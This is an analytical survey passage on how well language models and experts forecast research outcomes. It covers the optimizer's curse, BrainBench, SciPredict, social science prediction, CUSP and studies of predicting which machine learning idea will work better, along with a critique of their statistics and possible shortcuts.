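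### The optimizer's curse

The idea with the highest forecast in a pool usually ranks first partly because its forecast is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the option chosen is still worth zero. With 30 such options, the average shortfall rises to 2.04.

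Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler originally reported. In their 2007 correction, they consider three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart. The chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, not by 0.22 as first reported.

The curse can be severe at the accuracies in the table. Suppose each estimate is the idea's true value plus random noise. With ten ideas and an accuracy of 64.4%, the top-ranked idea looks 3.5 standard deviations better than average and turns out to be 0.67 better. At 77%, it looks about 2.1 better and turns out to be 1.15 better. The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, using a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives in the context of training language models:

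share of the estimate to keep = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of noise)

This share equals ρ², which is 19% at an accuracy of 64.4% and 56% at 77%. Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion doesn't change the order of the ideas. The gains in the table already account for the winner's curse, because they are the true values of the chosen ideas.

Shrinking can change the order of the estimates when some are more reliable than others. Suppose a small change to a familiar method has an estimated value of 1, and the laboratory should keep 56% of that estimate. A strange new design has an estimated value of 2, but the laboratory should keep only 19%. After shrinking, the familiar method has the higher value, 0.56 compared with 0.38. Shrinking also matters when the laboratory decides whether even its best idea is worth the compute.

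Some forecasters already shrink their predictions partway. The R² and slope that Bansal and colleagues report for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that outcomes averaged about 80% of the change it predicted. A laboratory that uses measured results to pick winners needs to treat them with the same caution as forecasts. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the experiments companies select for launch often have inflated results.

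All these calculations assume that very large errors are rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails, choosing only options with ever higher scores eventually does no better than choosing at random. If the errors are instead light-tailed and the true values have no upper limit, stricter selection keeps finding better options. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true scores could fall as selection on an imperfect score became stricter, which cannot happen in the simple model of independent noise.

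This could happen in a laboratory. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example, which has 77% pairwise accuracy, misreads one idea in a hundred and predicts an enormous gain for it regardless of its merit. Its accuracy falls only to about 76.5%. A pool of ten ideas has a 10% chance of including a misread idea, and the expected gain falls from 1.15 to 1.04. With a hundred ideas, that chance is 63%, and the expected gain falls from 1.88 to 0.69. The laboratory would now do better with ten ideas than with a hundred, unless somebody checks the most surprising forecasts before using the compute.

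## Can language models forecast results in neuroscience and other sciences better than experts?

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) compared 15 language models with 171 neuroscience experts on BrainBench, a test of distinguishing real research findings from altered ones. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the experts 63.4%. Researchers have also tested models on physics, chemistry, biology and social science. Models and experts performed about equally in most of these comparisons, and people clearly did better in one. The tests differ greatly in what the forecaster has to do.

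### How BrainBench works

Each BrainBench question consists of two versions of an abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. One is the original, and the other has the same background and methods but different results. The forecaster has to pick the original.

The changes are small. An editor might swap the roles of two brain regions, or replace "decreases" with "increases". In one example from the instructions for editors, the original abstract reports that the process that strengthens connections between neurons is enhanced and the process that weakens them is deficient. In the altered version, the first is impaired and the second is enhanced. Editors must also change any later sentence that depends on the result, so that the altered abstract is wrong about the brain but doesn't contradict itself. Neuroscientists wrote the 200 questions used for the main results, and GPT-4,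 an OpenAI model from 2023, generated another 100.

Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists and excluded 31 for reasons such as failing attention checks or admitting to cheating. Most of the rest were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff, with an average of ten years' experience. Each participant answered six of the 200 main questions and three generated by GPT-4, and rated their own confidence and expertise on each. The researchers dropped any answer if the participant recognised the study.

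The models didn't answer in words. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text, so researchers can measure how much a passage surprises it. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the tokens in the passage)

If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token were picked at random from ten equally likely ones. Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of both versions of an abstract and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

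The two versions share most of their words, so their perplexities are usually close. Suppose a model assigns one word of the real result twice the probability of its replacement. In a 250-token abstract, if nothing else differs, the two perplexities are only about 0.3% apart. The model still gets the question right, because its answer is whichever version has the lower perplexity. The words after the change also matter, since the model predicts each one from everything before it. Luo and colleagues show examples in which a model favored the wrong version at the first altered word and the right one by the end of the abstract.

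### The scores

The 15 models came from four families: Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022, and Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral, which followed between May and September 2023. All are now more than three years old, so their scores show what early language models could do.

All 15 models beat the average expert. When Luo and colleagues counted only answers from people whose self-rated expertise on that question was in the top 20%, the experts' accuracy rose to only 66.2%. The models were ahead in all five subfields tested (behaviour and cognition, cells and molecules, brain circuits, disease, and development and repair), so the experts' low average wasn't the result of one unfamiliar area.

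The 63.4% is the accuracy of individual experts, and a panel might do better. If five experts each had that accuracy and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 74% of the time, which is still below the models' average. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about as well as models many times larger. Models given extra training for conversation did worse than their original versions. Luo and colleagues suspect that this training interferes with scientific inference, and they warn that asking a model for its judgement in words may be less reliable than reading its probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal those probabilities, so in most later tests researchers have had to ask in words.

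The team then built BrainGPT by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text from 100 journals, covering 2002 to 2022. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, here equal to about 8% of the model's size. BrainGPT scored 3 percentage points higher than the original model. That is a modest gain for so much specialist training data, and it suggests that the original model had already learned most of what BrainBench tests.

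The team measured each model's confidence by the gap in perplexity between the two versions. When they ranked each model's answers by this gap and divided them into 20 groups, accuracy was higher in the groups with larger gaps. Experts were also right more often when they felt more confident. Luo and colleagues call both well calibrated, but a gap in perplexity isn't a probability, so this is weaker than strict calibration. A laboratory could still use the ranking to decide which forecasts to trust first.

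### Ruling out memory

Training on the real abstracts would lower a model's perplexity on them, meaning that it would predict their words more accurately. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of this contamination by comparing each model's perplexity on a text with how well zlib, an ordinary file-compression program, compressed it. If zlib compresses a text poorly but the model predicts it well, the model has probably memorised it. Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't.

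In the team's own data, this check barely distinguished scientific papers known to be in a model's training data from papers known to be outside it. It can apparently detect a text that a model has seen many times, but it would probably miss a paper the model had seen only once.

The training cut-off dates are better evidence. Galactica's training data ends in July 2022, Llama 2's in September and Falcon's in December, all before the journal published the abstracts. Mistral's cut-off is unknown. Some of the studies might have appeared as preprints (drafts posted online before a journal accepts them) before these cut-offs. This is more likely for papers from early 2023 than for those from that autumn, but the models did no better on the early ones.

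The team also trained three small models from scratch on the same neuroscience papers, using the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They left out preprints and everything in BrainBench, so the models couldn't have scored well by remembering the answers. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the experts. The largest, with 774 million, scored 72%. The training text matters as well as size. Phi-3, a Microsoft model from April 2024, scored 82.5% with 3.8 billion parameters, about half as many as the smaller Llama 2 and Mistral models.

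### Is spotting the altered abstract too easy?

In their paper on predicting which of two AI research ideas works better, Wen and colleagues dismiss BrainBench as easy because even a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scores above 80% on it. They consider it harder and more realistic to compare two independently written idea descriptions that contain no results.

Luo and colleagues take the success of small models trained from scratch as a sign that language models learn the underlying patterns of neuroscience. A sceptic could reply that if a model with under a billion parameters can beat experts, the test may reward familiarity with how neuroscience papers are written. The small Llama 2 model also supports this objection, because it did about as well as the larger models without any fine-tuning.

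Luo and colleagues ran two experiments that partly explain how the models identified the real results. First, they showed the models only the sentences containing the changed results, without the background or methods. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models weren't simply choosing the more natural phrase. Then they surrounded the results with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models did better than with no context but significantly worse than with the original context, so they must have been using information about the particular study.

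But some of that information may come from hindsight. Scientists write their abstracts after they know the results, and they choose the background to suit. For example, an abstract that opens by saying researchers have long assumed a brain region suppresses fear may well go on to report that it doesn't. The altered version keeps the same opening, so a reader who knows the conventions of scientific writing could pick the real result while knowing little about fear. A scientist planning the experiment has no such introduction. Removing the context can't show how much the hindsight helps, because it also removes the description of the methods. A stricter test would use a plan the researchers wrote before collecting any data.

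Wen and colleagues are right that the task was easy for language models, but people found it hard. Experts with ten years in the field read the same introductions and still got more than a third of the questions wrong, so whatever the models picked up on wasn't obvious to experienced researchers.

The formula that converts pairwise accuracy into a correlation also doesn't apply to BrainBench scores. It is for comparing two ideas drawn from a pool, each with its own value, whereas the two BrainBench options are alternative results of a single experiment. A forecaster could identify every result correctly and still not help a laboratory choose which experiment to run, unless it could also forecast how useful each result would be.

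### Combining experts and models

Experts and models struggled with different questions. Luo and colleagues found that agreement about which questions were hard had an average correlation of 0.75 between pairs of models but only 0.15 between models and experts. An expert could therefore correct some of a model's mistakes even while making more mistakes overall.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, using the questions GPT-4 had written. They combined the answers of human experts with those of three Llama 2 chat models from 2023. They used a logistic regression that gives each team member a weight and counts an answer more when that member is more confident.

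Adding a human improved every team of models, and a human paired with one model did better than two models together. But when the researchers ignored how confident each member was and counted only which answer each one chose, teams with a human were no longer reliably better than teams of models.

The choice of questions and models favoured this result. Yáñez and colleagues used questions generated by GPT-4 because the gap between models and humans was smaller on them, and they avoided the strongest models because humans can add little to a model that far outperforms them. They acknowledge that the benefit may shrink as models improve. Still, their result shows that a laboratory shouldn't drop its experts merely because a model has a higher average score.

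### Physics, chemistry and biology without a finished abstract

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which forecasters read a description of an experiment and its measurements and predict the outcome without seeing a finished abstract. Its 405 questions cover 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology, and come from papers published after 31 March 2025. Specialists spent 7,380 hours preparing them, and the whole process cost $336,000.

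About 40% of the questions are multiple choice. Another 32% ask for a free-form answer, which a language model grades against an expert's criteria. The remaining 28% ask for a number, which must fall within a range that experts consider acceptable. The researchers turned off web search so that no model could look up the paper.

The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The newest models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in late 2025. The oldest and smallest was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. Three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and each answered questions in their own subfield that other people had written. The experts scored 9% in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics. The models also tended to score lowest in chemistry.

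Guessing could account for part of these scores. The multiple-choice questions had three or four options, so if each had one right answer, someone who guessed on all of them and got everything else wrong would score 10 to 13% overall. The weakest models scored barely above that. The best model and the average expert did better, but neither was accurate enough for a laboratory to rely on in all cases.

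The experts' one large advantage was knowing which questions they could answer. Sehwag and colleagues asked every forecaster to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each outcome was to predict without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on those they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy.

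For a laboratory, this difference could matter more than the average score. The experts got only 20% of the questions right overall, so they can't have given the top rating to more than about a fifth of them. But if an expert gave the top rating to 15 of 100 planned experiments, the laboratory could skip those 15 and expect about 12 of the expert's predictions to be right. The laboratory couldn't safely skip any experiments using a model with a slightly higher average but no reliable way to tell which of its answers are right.

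The laboratory might still benefit from the model by asking an expert when to trust it. The models were more accurate on questions that experts considered feasible, although the models' own ratings didn't identify those questions.

The models tested on BrainBench did seem to be more accurate when they were more confident, which may be partly due to how the researchers measured confidence. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the models' internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate themselves. A model might contain useful information about its reliability that its self-ratings don't reflect. These two studies alone can't establish whether the measurement method mattered, because they also used different questions and models.

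The models also had trouble working out which facts were relevant. When experts supplied background knowledge from earlier papers, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Most models benefited even from being given facts they already knew. But when a model had to write its own background notes before answering, its accuracy usually fell. General reasoning ability explains only part of the difference between models. Their SciPredict scores correlated at about 0.46 with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, so the exam scores account for about a fifth of the variation in SciPredict scores.

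### Experiments on people

Language models have done better at forecasting experiments in social science. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with a total of 119,330 American participants. The experiments measured 469 effects, such as how much a particular message changed people's answers.

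The team used GPT-4 to imitate the participants instead of asking it for a forecast. Suppose a survey experiment tests whether a message increases support for a policy. GPT-4 would answer the survey as a range of Americans, some who had read the message and some who hadn't. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the predicted effect.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's cut-off date, so memorization is unlikely to explain it.

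However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, an error that a correlation doesn't measure. If it predicts gains of 10 and 6 percentage points from two messages and the real gains are 5 and 3, it has correctly identified the better message. But a campaign relying on these predictions that needs at least 6 points to cover the cost of a message would pay for both and lose money on each.

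In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and experts were similarly accurate at predicting the results of a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous OpenAI model. Such a large improvement in one model generation is a good reason not to treat any of these scores as a lasting limit.

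Even within psychology, some kinds of results are harder to predict than others. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a message persuades young people but not old ones. AI researchers often deal with interactions too, such as when a training method helps a small model but does nothing for a large one.

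Language models may also have an advantage in social science that won't carry over to other fields. They learn from text that people wrote, and the survey experiments measure how people respond to text, so imitating a participant is close to what the models already do. They have no comparable way of imitating a chemical reaction or a training run.

### Forecasting whether a discovery will happen

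*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) tests whether models can anticipate scientific advances. Its benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines, including AI. Each event yields up to four kinds of question: whether the advance will happen by a certain date, which of four approaches will make it possible, how one might achieve it, and when it will become public.

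In one of the events, a study of drugs that act on the brain's opioid receptors found that one type made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without making the side effects worse. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, predicted that no such finding would appear by December 2025, but one did. The model also chose the wrong approach from the list of four and predicted that the discovery would come in November 2029.

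GPT-5.4 chose the right approach for 79% of all the events after its cut-off, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 70%. The weakest of the six models, Llama 3.3 from December 2024, scored 43%. When the models had to propose an approach themselves, their suggestions were often workable but rarely matched what scientists went on to do. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for matching the real approach, at only 3.3 out of 10.

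No model got more than 53% of the yes-or-no questions right, and Wu and colleagues conclude that models are close to chance at judging whether an advance will happen. This is weaker evidence about foresight than it seems, because the models did little better on events from before their cut-offs, where the answer could have been in their training data. The way the questions are written may partly explain the low scores. The "yes" questions describe real findings in detail, and the "no" questions describe altered versions of them. GPT-5.4 rejected the real opioid finding partly on the grounds that any finding that specific is unlikely to appear by a given date. That reasoning is sensible in general, but it fails on a test where a large share of the very specific findings are real.

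The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. The median error was four months for Llama 3.3 and more than two years for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. All six did worse than a rule that answers every question with the average date of the events, though only someone who already knew when the events happened could calculate that average.

Wu and colleagues then compared people with GPT-4o on 100 events in AI research, giving both the same background documents from before each event. People did better on all three types of question. They got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 40%. On questions about dates, their scores were equivalent to being about four months off, compared with six for GPT-4o.

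This is the clearest case in these studies of people beating a model, but it has two weaknesses. Many of the events had already happened when the participants answered. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered a result without realising it. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026. It scored 53% on the full set of multiple-choice questions, far below GPT-5.4's 79%, so the study doesn't show that people would beat a newer model.

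On CUSP's multiple-choice questions, the six models averaged 64% accuracy in neuroscience, 53% in AI and 48% in chemistry. BrainBench may therefore have tested language models in one of their better fields.

### How much depends on the form of the question

The table brings together the comparisons between models and people.

| Study | Task | Models compared with people | Models' result | People's result |
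|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Pick the real abstract from two | 15 models, 2022–2023 | 81% on average | 63% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Predict the outcome, in three formats | 15 models, 2024–2025 | 14–26% | about 20% |
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Predict the size of an effect | GPT-4, 2023 | strong correlation | similar when pooled |
| Lippert and colleagues | Predict the size of an effect | GPT-4, 2023 | correlation of 0.89 | 0.87 when pooled |
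| Wu and colleagues | Say whether an advance will happen | GPT-4o, 2024 | 52.5% | 73% |
| Wu and colleagues | Pick the right approach from four | GPT-4o, 2024 | 40% | 67% |

The form of the question affects how well models do. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions and asked models to answer in their own words, accuracy dropped for almost every model, though the experiments were the same. Questions that asked for a number were harder still. A model that can recognise the right result in a list may be unable to produce it, and a scientist planning an experiment doesn't usually have a list that is certain to contain the right answer.

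A model's score can depend heavily on whether it compares two findings or judges each separately. BrainBench and the yes-or-no part of CUSP both use real findings and altered versions of them, but BrainBench presents the two side by side, while CUSP presents them separately. Suppose a model gives every real finding a 20% chance of being true and every altered one a 10% chance. It would score 100% on side-by-side comparisons because it would always pick the real finding. On separate questions, the same probabilities would lead it to answer "no" every time and score 50% on an equal mix of real and altered findings. A laboratory choosing between two experiments needs only the comparison, but one deciding whether to run an experiment at all also needs accurate probabilities.

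Calibration also varies with question format. On CUSP's multiple-choice questions, the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from their accuracy by 2 or 3 percentage points on average. On the yes-or-no questions, the average gap ranged from 16 to 31 points across all six models.

The effect of question format on who wins is harder to determine, because the studies in the table also differ in their sciences, models and kinds of expert, and in whether they pooled the human forecasts or scored people individually. Only Wu and colleagues report how people and a model did on the same set of events in several formats. People led by about 20 points on yes-or-no questions and 27 on multiple choice, so the format can make a model look much better or worse without necessarily changing the winner. The models' large lead on BrainBench is still weak evidence that they would beat experts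 at planning research, because the benchmark uses a format that suits them and a subject that may suit them too.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are very large social science experiments that try out many interventions at once. Choosing among those interventions is the task closest to an AI laboratory's choice among ideas for improving a model. GPT-4's forecasts of the 606 effects were less accurate than its forecasts of the survey experiments, but about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of experts.

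## Can language models tell which of two machine learning ideas will work better?

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models can predict which of two ideas for reaching a research goal will do better on a set of benchmarks. The models read the goal and a description of each idea, but no results. GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning for the task, picked the better idea in 77% of pairs. Models without this training did no better than guessing. On a small sample of pairs from natural language processing, the part of machine learning that deals with text, the fine-tuned system scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%.

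The 77% result comes from a large test, but the model's win over experts comes from a very small one. Neither result shows whether the model judges ideas well or has only learned which kinds of idea tend to win in published papers.

### How the test works

When a conference paper compares two ideas on several benchmarks, the idea that wins on more of them counts as better. The margins don't affect this, so an idea that narrowly wins on three benchmarks and badly loses on two still counts as better.

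Human annotators checked the test pairs and rewrote or removed faulty ones. The most common error was a reversed scoring direction, such as when the automatic extraction treated higher perplexity as better. Other errors included results that didn't appear in the source paper and unfair comparisons with a method included only to mark the best or worst possible score. The first version of the study had 1,585 test pairs and the version in the conference proceedings has 1,444, though the abstract on the conference website still gives the older number.

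The system combines the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a retrieval agent that supplies the full text of papers from before the June 2024 cut-off. Retrieval alone helped little. With the same retrieval, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1 with retrieval but no fine-tuning scored 51.4%, according to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a later study of the same question. Training the model on its own reasoning didn't help either.

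### When the order changes the answer

The models without fine-tuning may have known more than these scores suggest, because Wen and colleagues' strict scoring gives no credit when the answer changes with the order of the ideas. Ordinary scoring would give half a point, so:

ordinary accuracy = strict accuracy + ½ × share of pairs where the order changes the answer

A model that always picks the first idea has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a strict accuracy of 0%. Mule and colleagues found that Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a strict accuracy of 2.7% on the pairs from Wen and colleagues before any fine-tuning. It was almost certainly choosing by position, because if it had consistently picked the worse idea instead, reversing its answers would have given nearly perfect predictions.

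Guessing therefore gives a strict score of 50% only if the model never changes its answer when the order of the ideas is swapped. A model that guesses and changes its answer on 20% of pairs would score 40%. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer that often, its strict score of 51.4% would mean an ordinary accuracy of 61.4%. Part of its improvement to 77% after fine-tuning may then have come from learning to ignore the order. A laboratory could get some of that benefit without fine-tuning by asking in both orders and treating a changed answer as a tie.

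Newer models also do better without special training, at least on a related task. Bansal and colleagues found that five models from 2026 were right 69% to 82% of the time when predicting whether an idea would raise or lower a score. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, because these models judged one idea at a time and half of the ideas were meant to lower the score. Still, the poor results of untuned models in 2025 are a weak guide to what current models can do.

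### The comparison with experts

To compare the system with humans, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 NLP experts and took the majority vote of five on each of 45 pairs of ideas. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit such a result reasonably well. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the experts, so the two ranges overlap a great deal.

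The system and the experts judged the same pairs, so a better test looks only at the pairs that one side got right and the other got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, the system alone would have been right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. Tossing a fair coin 23 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the experts were right on no more than one of the 16 pairs that the system got wrong, which is unlikely for experts who were right about half the time.

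The experts did no better than chance, even with five votes on each pair. But if five independent experts were each right 55% of the time, their majority vote would be right on only about 59% of pairs. The confidence interval includes 59%, so the sample can't rule out this modest level of skill.

The study therefore gives good evidence that the choices are hard for people, but only weak evidence that the system is better at them. Researchers would need about 160 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. With five experts judging each pair, that means 800 judgements instead of 225. The experts also lacked the knowledge that a laboratory's own staff would have of a project's code, its data and what has already failed.

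The strict scoring rule makes the comparison harder for the system, which loses a point if its answer changes when the two ideas are shown in the opposite order. An expert sees each pair only once, so can't lose a point this way.

### Testing for shortcuts

Wen and colleagues tested whether the system picks winners just by choosing the newer idea, the longer description or the idea with famous names attached. They concluded that it doesn't depend on these shortcuts, whereas people tend to favour newer ideas.

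They then used a language model to look for shortcuts that nobody had thought of. In each of 500 rounds, the model read five pairs, with the ideas sorted into those the system preferred and those it rejected, and suggested how the two groups differed. The researchers checked each suggestion against the whole test set and kept 289, dropping any that described the winning idea in fewer than 25% or more than 75% of pairs.

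Suppose the suggested shortcut is to prefer the more mathematically complex idea. A system that relied on it would do badly on pairs where the less complex idea won. Wen and colleagues flagged a shortcut if the system's accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

They flagged 34 of the 289 shortcuts, including preferences for more complex ideas and for ideas specialised to one task or field. Even for these 34, accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut failed averaged 61.3%, so no single shortcut explains most of the system's success.

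A combination of shortcuts could still explain the result. Suppose a forecaster has no understanding of the ideas and relies on 15 independent clues, such as length or fashionable vocabulary. If each clue points to the better idea 60% of the time and the forecaster follows the majority, it would be right on 79% of pairs. On pairs where any given clue points the wrong way, it would still be right 69% of the time because of the other 14, so testing the clues one at a time would not reveal that it relies on them.

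The real results look similar. Across all 289 suggestions, the system averaged 81.3% where the shortcut worked and 68.5% where it failed. A forecaster with real understanding could produce the same pattern, because a pair is harder to judge when the better idea lacks the features that good ideas usually have. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the system relies on misleading features.

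### Published ideas usually beat their baselines

Researchers who propose a new method compare it with existing ones, called baselines, and are more likely to publish if the new method wins. A forecaster choosing between a proposal and its baseline could therefore do well just by recognising which is the proposal, without judging which idea is better.

SMOTE is a machine learning method for data in which one category is rare, such as medical scans that show a tumour. It creates artificial examples of the rare category by blending real ones, and many researchers have proposed improved versions. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) found that 68 of 69 studies that proposed a method ranked their own as the best overall. The one exception was also the only study with a protocol registered in advance.

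New methods won 79% of individual comparisons with the original SMOTE, excluding ties. When Intharah and colleagues counted one result per dataset, decided by the majority of its metrics, the share rose to 84%. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) found a similar pattern in methods for choosing a model's input variables. New methods beat every baseline on an average of 78% of datasets. That average is somewhat inflated because, when a paper reported several set-ups, Ebiele and colleagues used the one that most favoured the new method.

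A forecaster that always recognised the proposal and used no other information might therefore match or beat the 77% that Wen and colleagues report. Two of the shortcuts they flagged, complexity and specialisation, would help it recognise the proposal, because authors often add a component to an existing method or adapt it to a particular task.

This may not explain everything. Some pairs may consist of two baselines or two versions of the same proposal. The experts read the same descriptions and could have used the same clue, yet they scored 49%. Even with only 45 pairs, that score is hard to explain if proposals are easy to recognise and nearly always win.

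Publication also affects the labels. A new method may win because its authors spent more effort tuning it than the baseline. Intharah and colleagues describe an independent benchmark in which Kovács ran 85 methods of this kind under the same conditions. For each type of classifier, the best method beat the original SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. A forecaster trained on published comparisons learns to predict what authors will report, which may differ from what a laboratory would find if it ran both ideas fairly.

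Wen and colleagues' test on unpublished ideas avoids part of this problem, because nobody had selected the ideas for their success. They started with 35 new ways of prompting language models, half from an AI agent and half from NLP experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Excluding ties left 33 pairs, each made up of a new idea and its baseline.

The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs, or 63.6%. The 95% confidence interval, 47% to 78%, includes both chance accuracy and the system's score on published pairs. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the new ideas won. If 21 of them beat their baselines, always choosing the new idea would have scored just as well. If most of them lost, 63.6% would be good evidence that the system can recognise a weak proposal.

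### Comparing ideas from different papers

Mule and colleagues reduced the problem by pairing ideas from benchmark leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods before it shut down. Both ideas in a pair had been proposed in papers, so recognising a proposal no longer identifies the winner. A language model wrote a research goal for each leaderboard and described each idea using the paper that introduced it, leaving out results, names and dates.

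This produced 11,488 pairs, 869 of them for testing. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to name the winner. It scored 77.1% under the strict rule. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 61.1% without special training for the task.

A model could also do well by picking the newer idea, because leaderboard scores tend to rise over time. The newer idea won in 482 of the test pairs and the older one in 185. In the other 202, both ideas came from the same year. A rule that picked the newer idea, and guessed when the years matched, would score 67%, which is higher than GPT-5's score. The descriptions contain no dates, but a model can often infer a method's approximate date from the techniques it uses.

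The fine-tuned model used more than the ideas' ages. It was right on 85% of pairs where the newer idea won and 70% of pairs where the older idea won. A model that relied on age alone would have got nearly all the pairs where the older idea won wrong. On pairs from the same year, where age doesn't help, the fine-tuned model scored 65%.

The way Mule and colleagues divided the data probably helped the model. No idea appeared in both training and testing, but both sets came from the same leaderboards and the same years. The model could therefore learn which techniques did well on a particular leaderboard in a particular period, and then recognise those techniques in the test. Some training examples were also newer than the test ideas, so the model could learn from later results that a laboratory wouldn't have when forecasting its own experiments.

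The test also left out pairs with similar scores. Every pair differs by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on its leaderboard. If scores follow a bell curve, about 43% of random pairs would be too close to qualify. The fine-tuned model scored 71% on pairs one standard deviation apart and about 85% on those with larger gaps. GPT-5 didn't improve as the gaps grew, and it scored only 56% on the pairs with the largest gaps.

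Results were much weaker outside NLP. Mule and colleagues collected 705 pairs from 2024 onwards in fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. The model that had scored 77.1% scored 45.7% on these pairs, about the same as GPT-5's 46%. The set includes pairs in which the two ideas performed similarly, which explains part of the drop. But a model with no skill that changed its answer on 15% of pairs would score 42.5%, so the two models may have little skill on this set.

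On the 52 pairs in this set whose papers are all from 2025, the best fine-tuned model was right on 30 and GPT-5 on 25. Mule and colleagues present this as evidence that fine-tuning produces skill and not just memory, but a difference of five pairs in a sample this small is as inconclusive as the comparison with experts.

They had more success with the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, where one version of their model scored 67.5%. They compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with retrieval but no fine-tuning, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 77%. The comparison is also rough because their copy of the test had 1,750 pairs, more than either version of the study by Wen and colleagues reports. Qwen3 may also have seen the papers in training, because Wen and colleagues chose the cut-off for GPT-4.1, and Qwen3's cut-off date is unknown.

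Still, a model trained on leaderboards could not have learned from them that a paper's own proposal beats its baseline, so its success on these pairs is some evidence that publication bias isn't the whole explanation. But it could have succeeded partly by recognising newer or more elaborate methods, which would help in both tests.

### Does the model reason about the ideas?

Mule and colleagues also tried to train models that explain their choices. An earlier version of the study, *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, presented these explanations as a possible reason to trust the forecasts.

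The researchers collected examples of reasoning from two sources. For 170 pairs, they took explanations from a paper that reported results for both ideas. For another 1,369, they used GPT-5's reasoning when it led to the right answer. Models fine-tuned on these examples predicted poorly, scoring 38% and 26%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its final answer is right. This raised the scores to 71% and 69%, still below the 77.1% of the model that had learned only to name the winner.

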